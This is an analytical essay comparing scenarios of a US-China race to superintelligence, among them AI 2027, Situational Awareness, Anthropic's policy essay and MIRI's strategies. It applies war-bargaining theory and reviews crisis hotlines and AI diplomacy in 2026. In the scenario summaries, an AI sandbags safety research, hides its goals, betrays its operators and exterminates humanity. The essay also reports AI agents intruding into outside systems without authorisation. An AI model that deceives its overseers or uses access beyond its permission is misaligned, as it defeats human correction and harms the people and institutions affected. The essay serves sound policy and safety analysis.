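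In the story, China is about six months behind in mid-2026, when its leader starts merging the country's AI research into one project around DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese intelligence steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model. The United States tries to sabotage DeepCent in return, but the attacks do little damage because DeepCent has cut its network off from the outside world. The stolen model doesn't make up for China's shortage of chips. By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, and is making a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week.

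OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. The model does better at some safety research when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been deliberately doing the work badly. Tools that monitor its internal activity detect a lot of thinking about deception and takeover. The evidence is not conclusive, and DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, the government sets up a committee of officials and company executives to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using the model.

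In the *AI 2027* "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals rather than OpenBrain's. China, now three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, but the president refuses because the United States is winning. During 2028 each country's AI convinces its own military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. In 2029 the two governments make peace by replacing both AIs with Consensus-1, which the AIs design together. Like them, it shares neither country's goals. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

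In the "slowdown" ending, two members change sides and the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 until the copies' lies contradict each other, and then shuts the model down. OpenBrain goes back to models that reason in readable English. The first of these speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so OpenBrain loses its lead. To make up for this, the president uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain most of the computing power of five American competitors, which leaves it with half the world's total and five times as much as China. By April 2028 OpenBrain has a superintelligence that seems to do what its operators want. DeepCent, which never felt able to slow down, has one that secretly does not care about China.

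The Chinese AI offers to betray Beijing in return for a share of the resources in space. The American AI accepts and reports the whole conversation to the White House, while Chinese leaders hear only about an attractive peace treaty. In 2030 China's AI systems help overthrow the Communist Party.

The two treaties look much the same from the outside, because in each, both countries install a new AI on their chips, under inspection, to enforce the terms. But in the race ending no human knows the real terms, and in the slowdown ending only the Americans do. Inspecting the chips would not protect a government if its own AI had negotiated against it.

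The slowdown ending also needs a lot to go right. The warning signs have to appear while people can still shut the model down, and someone has to have the authority to do it, which no US committee had in early December 2026. Researchers then have about three months to learn how to build an AI that reliably shares its operators' goals. Even if they succeed, a group of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the superintelligence, and *AI 2027* leaves open whether they ever give up that power.

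Kokotajlo and his co-authors call their technical assumptions in this ending optimistic, and they recommend neither path. In 2026 the team published a scenario it does recommend, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China agree to a verified deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

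### How AI 2027 compares with events

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, graded the story's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. It also gives a higher average of 75%, which it trusts less. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, a year that starts 21 months after the story was published. At 65% of the predicted pace, 21 months of progress takes about 32 months, so this stage would begin in late 2027 and end around mid-2029. The group expects a further delay because it thinks computing power and research staff will grow more slowly.

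The group graded its own work, and only the part that was easiest to predict. The predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends, while the endings depend on how a superhuman AI would behave and how ten frightened people would vote. A good score for 2025 is only weak evidence that the scenario is right about either.

The story's version of 2026 partly matches the real one. China's lag of about six months is close to the best estimates for mid-2026. But in the story China merges its AI companies, which it has not publicly done, and OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it, while the real American leaders are closer together. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reworks the story with two American competitors only a month behind the leader. A company with such a small lead could hardly slow down alone without being overtaken.

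*My response to AI 2027* (2025) disputes the last step of the race ending, the biological attack. It argues that the story gives only one side superhuman abilities, and that the attack would be far less certain to work if the people under attack had advanced AI too. This is a good objection if anyone would still have powerful AI independent of Consensus-1. In the story nobody does, because Consensus-1 has replaced the AI systems of both great powers by 2030.

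### Aschenbrenner's offer to the losing side

Aschenbrenner's ending is much less detailed. In Situational Awareness, an American-led coalition of democracies gets about two years ahead and uses part of that lead to work on safety. It then offers China and other rivals a deal "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". The United States would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on who may build it. Aschenbrenner also wants the deal to discourage a desperate rival from attacking Western AI projects at the last minute.

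He considers an earlier treaty "fanciful" because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would not have changed the balance. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a secret programme could decide the race. This argument is serious if AI research speeds up enormously, but much weaker at today's pace.

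The deal would come at a time when both sides have reasons to reject it. Chinese leaders would have to be sure they will lose the race and still not attack, though Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first. They would also have to trust a promise that the United States could soon break without much risk. American leaders would have to make a generous offer when they least need a deal. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the president is in nearly the same position and refuses to negotiate.

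Aschenbrenner's precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, where the United States offered help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. But that history does not fit his plan well. The United States was the only nuclear power in 1946, when it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal and tested its own bomb three years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, when five countries had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union helped write it.

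The United States also lacks the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner's endgame depends on. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his major predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong and four undecided or too early to judge. The wrong one was that open models would fade. This matters because a country cannot easily stay two years ahead while anyone can download a model that is only months behind.

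### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy essay from May, describes two possible outcomes and argues that American policy will decide between them.

In the first scenario, Washington stops chip smuggling, closes off Chinese access to data centres abroad and makes distillation much harder. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. China does not match a major American model released that year until 2029 or 2030. Democracies set the rules for AI, and the United States can use its lead to press Beijing to cooperate on safety.

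In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or sells China more chips. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba build cheap data centres across the developing world, which they can do because American chips are meeting demand in China. Companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them properly.

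The difficulty of reaching the first outcome depends on how large a lead it requires. If China was seven months behind in mid-2026, its developers would have to advance at about 80% of the American pace to be 12 months behind by mid-2028, and at only about 30% to be 24 months behind. A stricter chip policy could plausibly produce a 12-month lead, but a 24-month lead would require Chinese progress to slow drastically or American progress to accelerate.

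Anthropic assumes that smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation keep Chinese developers close. How much these contribute is uncertain. If Chinese developers can stay close through their own research, closing the loopholes will help the United States less than the essay suggests. The November rule has since narrowed one loophole, renting chips abroad.

The essay proposes tighter chip controls, action against distillation and government support for American AI exports, all of which would help Anthropic's business. In the future it advocates, Chinese AI companies barely compete outside a small group of autocracies, which would leave more customers for Anthropic. This commercial interest is a good reason to want independent evidence that the loopholes matter as much as Anthropic claims, though it doesn't make the company's argument wrong. Amodei has also asked for a law that could block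 Anthropic's own models.

A more serious weakness is that people keep control of AI in both versions. Anthropic warns that a close race would make companies less careful, but neither version includes an accident caused by that carelessness. Anthropic also calls a large American lead "a powerful deterrent to aggression" and never considers that China might sabotage American AI to prevent such a lead. Neither version really ends the race, and Anthropic acknowledges that it expects the contest to continue with no finish line.

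### MIRI's four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compares four strategies. It rates each one low, medium or high on four dangers: loss of control, misuse by terrorists and others, war between great powers, and a lasting bad outcome such as a global dictatorship.

MIRI prefers a halt. Countries would first build an "off switch", the laws, institutions and technical tools to stop dangerous AI development whenever they decided to. They would later use it, and the halt might last decades while researchers learned to build superintelligence safely. MIRI rates the first three dangers as low in this scenario and the danger of a lasting bad outcome as medium.

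The second strategy is a US national project, much like Aschenbrenner's. To succeed, the United States must stay ahead, keep its AI away from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, keep control of the AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from seizing power at home. MIRI rates every danger high except misuse, which it rates low because the government would guard the models.

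In the third scenario, light-touch development, private companies remain in charge of AI development, roughly as they are now. MIRI rates the risks of loss of control and misuse as high, and the other two dangers as medium. It doesn't expect this arrangement to last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armed forces.

The fourth scenario is the threat of sabotage, of which MAIM is one version. It requires security strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival governments to see what a project is doing and disable it. MIRI rates the risk of war as high, misuse as low, and the other two risks as medium.

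These ratings are judgements without probabilities, and they seem to favour the halt. MIRI's rating of the national project accounts for all the ways it could go wrong, but its rating of the halt largely assumes that countries have agreed to it and enforced it. MIRI mentions separately that a halt would be difficult to implement. A failed halt, in which one country secretly continued, could carry much higher risks of war and loss of control. A fair comparison would rate an attempt at each strategy, including attempts that fail.

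### Comparing the endings

| Scenario | Who leads | What China does | Does human control hold? | How it ends | Critical assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | US, by months | Steals a model, then seeks a pause | No | A sham peace, then extinction | AI can hide its goals until it is too powerful to stop |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | US, after losing its lead for a time | Keeps racing with an AI that betrays it | Only in the US, through a small committee | A treaty that deceives Beijing, then US dominance | Researchers solve the control problem in about three months |
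| Situational Awareness | US and allies, by about two years | Accepts terms when it is sure to lose | Yes, if the lead buys enough time | Limits on who may build superintelligence | China neither attacks first nor distrusts the offer |
| Anthropic, large lead | US, by 12–24 months | Falls behind for lack of chips | Assumed | Rivalry continues on American terms | Loopholes are what keep China close |
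| Anthropic, close race | US, by a few months | Catches up and adopts AI faster | Assumed | Rivalry continues, with more Chinese influence | Washington leaves the loopholes open |
| MIRI, halt | Nobody | Joins the halt | Yes, while the halt lasts | A pause of perhaps decades | Countries can agree and catch cheats |
| MIRI, national project | US | Races, and may fight | High risk of losing it | US dominance at best | The project overcomes every obstacle |
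| MIRI, light touch | Private companies | Keeps competing | High risk of losing it | Probably turns into another scenario | Governments stay out of the way |
| MIRI, sabotage | Nobody for long | Threatens US projects and faces the same threat | Medium risk of losing it | Slow progress, an agreement or war | Each country can see and disable the other's projects |

Scenarios are good at exposing what a plan leaves out. A strategist can recommend winning first and negotiating later without explaining why the winner would negotiate, but a scenario writer has to decide what the president does. In *AI 2027*, the president refuses to negotiate. A real president might agree, but Aschenbrenner's plan needs to give a reason to expect that.

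Scenarios are much worse at showing what will happen. A story with 20 steps, each 90% likely given the ones before it, has only a 12% chance of coming true in full. Extra detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to be right. Kokotajlo and his co-authors aim for accuracy and call their story a forecast, but they describe the task as "impossible" and compare it to predicting the course of a third world war. When they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Anthropic and MIRI use scenarios to argue for policies, so they had even less reason to choose the most probable path.

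These authors all work in the United States, so the decisions they attribute to China are guesses made from outside the country. The scenarios also barely cover the possibility that AI progress slows on its own, which would make many of the proposed measures less urgent.

None of these scenarios describes in any detail how a war between the United States and China would start. The summary of *AI 2027* says that the race will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender", and that a country facing surrender may choose to fight. But China accepts a deal in both of the story's endings, although in one its leaders first consider war to get a slowdown.

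## How the race could lead to war

A war between the United States and China would leave both worse off than many deals they could have made beforehand. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why states fight anyway. Suppose the two countries are arguing over stakes worth 100 points, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 points. Each can expect 40 points from fighting, half of the 80 that remain. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40.

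Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments may fail to reach such a deal. One is that they cannot safely reveal what they know about their own strength. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians would not have believed it if it had told them, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. AI is even harder to judge from outside than an army. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and predicts that the problem will get worse once developers keep their best models internal for longer.

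The other reason is that a state may be unable to commit itself to a deal. A country that expects to become much stronger can promise not to exploit its new strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise later. Its rival may prefer to fight a preventive war while it still has a good chance of winning. The rival may do so even without expecting an attack because, in Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other country is stronger. This can happen even if the two governments understand each other perfectly and neither is greedy.

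### When an expected AI lead makes war worthwhile

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for preventive war. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state prefers to fight when:

Δ(1 − d) > d

Δ is the expected rise in the other state's chance of winning a war, and d is the share of the stakes that a war would destroy. The left side is the declining state's gain from fighting now instead of later, and the right side is the loss from fighting.

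Suppose Chinese leaders expect an AI lead to raise the American chance of winning from 50% to 90%. Δ is then 0.4. If d is 0.2, the left side is 0.32, so China prefers war. In points, China can expect 40 from fighting now. If it waits, the United States could expect 72 from a war (90% of 80), so China would have to concede 72 to keep the peace, leaving it with 28. The United States could offer to take only 55 points permanently, which both countries would prefer to war now. But Chinese leaders know that a government that can get 72 by force has little reason to settle for 55.

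If the lead would raise the American chance only to 60%, Δ is 0.1 and the left side is 0.08, well below 0.2. China would have to concede 48 points and would keep 52, more than it could expect from fighting. Chinese leaders would dislike the American lead but would have no reason to start a war over it.

The more destructive the war, the larger the shift in power has to be:

| Share of the stakes that war would destroy | Rise in the American chance of winning above which China would fight |
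|---|---|
| 10% | 11 percentage points |
| 20% | 25 percentage points |
| 33% | 50 percentage points |
| 50% | 100 percentage points |

From an even start, the American chance of winning can rise by at most 50 points. In this model, China therefore never gains from a war that would destroy a third or more of what is at stake, as a nuclear war surely would. A preventive attack makes sense only if Chinese leaders expect the fighting to stay limited. Suppose they think that striking American data centres has a 10% chance of starting a war that destroys 90% of the stakes, and otherwise does little damage. The expected loss, d, is then 9%, and a shift of about ten points towards the United States is enough to make an attack worthwhile for China.

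That last calculation makes a strike look better than it is, because Powell assumes that a war settles the dispute for good, and delaying an American project by six months would not. The argument also requires a fast shift in power. If the shift took decades, the United States could make concessions along the way to compensate for its later demands on China. If AI research suddenly became ten times faster, there would be little time for such concessions.

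A believable American promise of restraint would make war less likely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concludes that such a promise would be hard to make if rivals were very confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them. If they were less sure, which the paper considers more realistic, restraint might reassure them enough to prevent a war. Delaney suggests that developers could train American AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build an AI without that safeguard. He doubts that the United States would accept such strict limits. He adds that even a dominant United States might leave China alone if crushing it risked heavy losses, for example because some Chinese nuclear weapons had survived.

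### A deliberate strike on a leading project

The most direct route to war is an attack on the project that seems about to win the race. Much as with MAIM, the attacker has to see the threat in time, be able to do lasting damage and accept the risk of retaliation. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), governments would be especially likely to take that risk if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly.

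Hastings-Woodhouse wants any centralised American project to plan for a nuclear-armed state threatening to strike it, possibly with nuclear weapons. She wants the plans to be about as detailed as those the United States kept for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. The plans would be most useful if they included ways to stop the crisis, such as pausing the project and letting the rival confirm the pause.

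Each country might also worry that the other would disable its AI first. Powell shows that peace can break down if attacking first gives a large enough advantage. If war would destroy 20% of the stakes, the advantage is large enough when attacking first raises a country's chance of winning by 13 percentage points and being attacked first lowers it by the same amount. Fearon doubts that such fears often start wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons before that July. Past peace is less reassuring with AI, because its capabilities change every few months.

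### Why the United States did not bomb China's nuclear programme

The United States considered a preventive attack on China in the early 1960s, when China was building its first atomic bomb. President Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be the worst event of the decade. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that his administration asked the Soviet Union about joint action and discussed commando raids with Taiwan's government. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001), a collection of the documents, includes an April 1963 study in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff examined ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban, from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on its weapons facilities.

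Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, compared four methods of attack in April 1964:

- An American air raid would need too many flights to destroy the sites completely.
- Taiwan's air force could not do the job alone, and Washington could not convincingly hide its help.
- Sabotage by agents already in China was impractical because the United States had none available.
- A team of 100 commandos from Taiwan could do great damage but not destroy a whole facility.

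Johnson warned that the United States might not know about every target, and that an attack would delay China's nuclear program by perhaps four or five years. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He had also argued in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because China would still be far weaker than the United States and would have to remain cautious.

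On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that it was better to let China test a nuclear bomb than to launch an unprovoked attack alone. They still hoped for joint action with Moscow, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. Johnson was also campaigning for election on a peace platform and wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

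American intelligence had been poor. In late August the CIA expected no test before 1965, because it assumed that China would use plutonium and did not yet have enough. The bomb used uranium from a plant that the agency thought was behind schedule. It would be even harder for a government to find out whether a rival's AI can improve itself, because the evidence would not show up in aerial photographs.

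The case gives some reason for optimism. The United States held back even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and today both countries have them. But American officials had decided they could tolerate a Chinese bomb, and leaders who expected to lose their country's independence might be less patient. Other preventive strikes did go ahead, against countries that had no nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in 2025.

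### Taiwan and its chip factories

China claimed Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there, and it could attack for reasons unrelated to AI. But Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war over the island would also affect the race.

Fearon describes a commitment problem that arises when the territory in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. This led to a costly war that, in Fearon's view, both sides had wanted to avoid. Powell adds that concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. The danger comes from a concession that changes it a great deal at once, as ceding control of Taiwan's chip factories might.

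China probably could not capture Taiwan's chip factories and keep them running, because they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers. A blockade or invasion would more likely cut off everyone's supply. American AI companies would lose more than Chinese ones, which already have trouble getting the best chips. As a side effect, the better US export controls work, the less Chinese AI companies would lose if the factories stopped. China's wider economy would still suffer, because it buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan.

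The AI race would give China another reason to attack Taiwan if Chinese leaders believed that American progress depended on a steady supply of new chips, and that cutting off that supply would slow the US soon enough to matter. A blockade would work slowly, since it would not affect the chips already in American data centres. It would do little to stop a breakthrough expected within months, but could make more sense in a race lasting many years.

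A US president who thought that losing Taiwan's chip factories meant losing the race would have more reason to fight for them. New factories in Arizona reduce that pressure, but Beijing might take them as a sign that the United States would be less willing to defend the island.

### An accident mistaken for an attack

A war could also begin with an act neither government intended. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on their own initiative. If an American AI agent did the same to a Chinese military network, Beijing would have to decide whether Washington had sent it.

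An American denial would not settle the question, because Washington would probably also deny a real attack. Fearon describes a similar problem in July 1914. Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders had expected "some blustering" and paid little attention.

The same intrusion would look far more threatening in a crisis. Suppose a runaway AI agent has a 1% chance of causing such an intrusion in any given week. In calm times, Chinese analysts might put the chance of a deliberate American attack that week at 0.1%, so an intrusion would be ten times as likely to be an accident as an attack. During a confrontation over Taiwan, they might put the chance of an attack at 5%, and an attack would then be five times as likely as an accident.

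A mistake like this could cause a war only if the intrusion threatened something vital, such as control of nuclear weapons, and the victim's leaders believed they could not wait for an investigation. Secure nuclear submarines give them time, and an incident channel could help if they trusted what they heard on it.

A third country could try to cause such a mistake. In 1965 the US Navy suggested that China might attack the United States with submarine-launched missiles and make the Soviet Union look responsible. Burr and Richelson note that China did not test-launch such a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s. Disguising the origin of a cyberattack is much easier, and many more governments and criminal groups could do it.

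Governments can also misread the scale of a real attack. Robert Johnson warned in 1964 that Beijing or Moscow could mistake a limited bombing of China's nuclear sites for the start of a major assault. Missiles aimed at a data centre near a large city would create the same danger.

### What war games can show

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites a war game about the race to superintelligence in which countries that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. No treaty protected their independence after the leader deployed its AI, so they could see that AI as a threat to their existence. This is the commitment problem that Fearon describes. But the game was built on the assumption that AI would transform the world. Real leaders would have to decide whether to believe that, and they would be risking the destruction of their cities.

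*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) replaced the human players with AI models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. One country had better technology and the other had stronger conventional forces. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for 21 games and over 300 turns in total. Both players moved at the same time, with options ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear attack.

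The study describes the models' reasoning as sophisticated, but a model can reason well and still make a disastrous choice. The games are better evidence of how AI advisers might behave than of what a president or a Chinese leader would do. The behavior of AI advisers is becoming more relevant as the Pentagon develops AI agents to help plan campaigns and carry out strikes. Still, 21 games among three models is a small sample, and newer models may play differently.

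### Reasons to expect peace

Many leaders may never believe that AI could give a rival a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that policymakers will dismiss the idea as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence or experience of it. In the earlier example, where war destroys 20% of the stakes, even a possible 40-point shift would justify war only if Chinese leaders thought the shift was more than about 62% likely. The same disbelief could also lead policymakers to ignore the danger of losing control of AI.

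Better information could remove this protection. Powell points out that Britain went to war with Germany in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted. Openness about American AI might calm Beijing if it showed that the US lead was small, but it could alarm Beijing if it showed that the lead was large and growing.

Nuclear weapons are a stronger reason for restraint, although they have not always kept leaders from taking enormous risks. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war between one in three and even. Nuclear weapons are probably better at preventing a large, deliberate attack than at preventing a series of smaller steps that each look manageable.

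Trade also makes war more costly, but the effect is modest. The United States and China traded about $580 billion of goods in 2024, or about 2% of the American economy. Losing that trade would cost more than this figure, because factories in each country depend on parts and minerals from the other. But both governments are trying to reduce that dependence. Britain and Germany also went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners.

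Fear of a rival's growing power usually leads to war only when combined with other causes. Russia's military growth alarmed German leaders in 1914 and made them more willing to risk a general war, but they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down over Serbia. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that even when the conditions for war are present, predicting whether a particular dispute will end in war is like predicting a coin toss. A surprise attack on a data centre in peacetime seems the least likely of the three routes. A more plausible danger is a crisis over Taiwan in which leaders take greater risks because they think time is against them, and then misread a cyber incident.

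## Warning channels and rules on human control of weapons

In the lightest form of US-China cooperation, the two countries would warn each other of serious AI incidents and keep people in charge of military decisions, but both would remain free to build whatever AI they liked. This is meant to help a government whose AI causes an alarming accident abroad explain what happened quickly and believably, before the victim retaliates. The United States would keep almost all of its lead, since it would not have to delay a model or sell a chip. The race would also continue at full speed, so the main benefit would be a lower risk of war by mistake.

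### AI agents in other people's systems

Two cases from 2026 show how such a mistake could begin. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An American company's AI agent also entered an Australian government portal without authorisation. Hugging Face is an American company and Australia is a close ally, so neither had much reason to suspect that Washington had ordered an attack. Chinese investigators who found a similar agent inside one of their ministries would see software from an American company, perhaps a Pentagon supplier, running on American computers.

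Many of the 80 incidents in California's lawsuit against OpenAI may have been minor. But if each had even a 1% chance of reaching a Chinese government system, there would be a 55% chance that at least one did.

### How a warning would travel

To use a hotline for warnings, the two governments have to agree which events require a notice and who may send one.

A warning to Beijing after an AI accident can fail at any of several steps. A private company would first have to notice what its agent had done and tell Washington. A US official would then send Beijing a message explaining which system the agent had entered, what it could still do there and how to shut it out. A duty officer in Beijing would check that the message was genuine and take it to someone with the authority to hold back a response.

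The trigger for a warning has to be clear enough for officials to recognise quickly. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that risked detonating a nuclear weapon. Few events qualified, and all were clearly serious. AI incidents range from a chatbot giving bad advice to an uncontrolled agent in another country's military network. If the threshold is too low, an important warning may arrive among hundreds of trivial ones, but if it is too high, officials may still be debating whether to send a notice when the other country finds the agent.

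### What earlier hotlines achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis, the US government took about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments opened a direct line the following year. They chose teleprinters over telephones because written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of an interpreter's mistake. Operators tested the line every hour.

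The hotline was useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, the US Navy launched aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were going to investigate the attack. Soviet forces might have detected the planes, but they could not have seen why the planes were there.

A reliable hotline does not make leaders believe each other. In 1979 President Carter used the hotline to Moscow to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and Carter publicly called this false.

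American officials have had trouble getting China to answer calls during crises. When a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, Chinese officials left the American ambassador's calls unanswered for hours. The two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008, but China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

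China has also cut off contact deliberately. It cancelled talks between military commanders in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. It agreed to resume them in November 2023, but suspended separate arms-control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Beijing tends to treat such contact as part of the wider relationship and withdraw it in protest, while Washington wants it most when relations are worst. An AI channel would be more dependable if duty officers could accept a message without first asking the leadership, and if both governments promised to keep the line open during disputes.

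### When a warning is worth believing

In the earlier example of a confrontation over Taiwan, an unexplained intrusion was five times as likely to be an American attack as an accident. Chinese analysts would therefore put the chance of an attack at 83%. Suppose Washington would send a notice saying the intrusion was an accident after 90% of accidents, but would also send a false one after 30% of attacks, to gain time. A notice would then lower the analysts' estimate only to about 63%. If Washington would lie after just 5% of attacks, the same notice would lower it to 22%.

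Washington could make its warnings more believable by including information that would ruin a real attack, such as which accounts the agent was using and how to lock it out. An attacker would rarely share that information. Washington might also be reluctant to share it, because the details could expose weaknesses in a company's model or in US surveillance.

A warning channel makes silence look more suspicious, a drawback its supporters seldom mention. On the first set of numbers, an intrusion with no notice would have a 97% chance of being an attack. But Washington would also be silent if the company had missed the accident or hidden it. A channel to Beijing therefore depends on companies reporting quickly to Washington, which is another reason to limit liability only for those that report promptly.

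### The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement of 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the American delegation treated the talks as a specialised way to manage the risks of AI. China seemed to see them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. If Beijing still sees AI talks that way, it may suspend them in the next dispute, as it did with military talks.

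The most specific result came in Lima that November, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of the talks planned for 2026, called it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president, which Asia Society blames mainly on how the channel was staffed.

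### The summits of May, September and November 2026

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in reviving the talks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed US and Chinese officials, who quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. China announced a new AI dialogue after the visit.

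Treasury Secretary Bessent took charge of the American side of the talks. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the meeting planned for September as the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. Economic officials met in New York just before Xi's visit to Washington and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News).

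Trump played down the prospects on 24 September, saying that superintelligence would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He added that China agreed. But Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

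Both governments confirmed in writing two commitments from the Washington summit. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), is nearly the same but refers to AI rather than SI. It also records an agreement between the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

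Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. According to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it is also unclear what the two governments would have to tell each other. The involvement of economic officials could also cause delays. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese military network, the intrusion would be both an AI incident and a military crisis, and officials could lose time working out which channel to use.

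Before the third summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to go further. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he spoke of exchanging "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Good tests could help Chinese developers find dangerous abilities in models that anyone will be able to download. But they could also show China which abilities most worry American officials, so Washington would probably share general methods more readily than results.

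Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on renting chips took effect. In Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said it must always remain under human control. Trump named superintelligence, energy and farm products as areas for cooperation. The account mentions neither the incident channel nor the November round of the dialogue, so it does not show whether the channel was working.

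American officials made the larger claims after they had flown home. Bessent said on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The same day, Trump told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. In the same briefing he pressed American communities to accept more data centres, so he probably did not mean a limit on development.

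| Subject | What American officials say | What Chinese accounts say |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (2024) | Both presidents affirmed it | The same |
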